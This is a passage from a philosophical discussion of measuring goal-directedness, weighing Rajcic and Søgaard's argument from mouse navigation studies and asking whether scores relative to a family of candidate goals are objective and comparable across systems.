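Rajcic and Søgaard also draw on biology to suggest that behaviour can be directed without being directed at anything in particular. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on mice that learned the general structure of a task and kept track of their progress through it. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this as showing that the mice did not need to represent a goal explicitly to reach it. This is some evidence that an animal can act purposefully without an inner representation of its goal. It is weaker evidence that the goal is indeterminate, because a mouse that doesn't represent the cheese it is heading for may still reliably reach it, and would change its route if the cheese moved.

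The best reply to the charge that these measures are subjective is that a relation can be as objective as a property. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI agents, argues that the measures turn a matter of interpretation into an explicit relation between behaviour and a family of candidate objectives, because they state those objectives openly. It also says that a high score shows only that pursuing some objective in the family approximates the behaviour well, not that the objective is the system's own.

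Such a relation can also be checked, because two observers who agree on the family, the model of error and the environment will calculate the same score for the same policy. The mouse that goes left 80% of the time scores zero for getting cheese no matter who does the calculation or what they hope to find. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures show the fit between a formal model and a system, but they deny that this fit reveals an underlying property. A score for a stated family can be useful without revealing one.

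A degree of goal-directedness needs to be comparable between systems, and measuring it relative to a family of goals makes comparison harder. Speed is relative too, but physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame of reference to another. For goal-directedness there are only one-way limits, such as the rule that adding goals to a family never lowers the maximum-entropy score for that family. These limits are not enough to calculate a mouse's score for direction from its score for cheese. If two laboratories score different systems on different families of goals, they cannot tell from the scores which system is more goal-directed.
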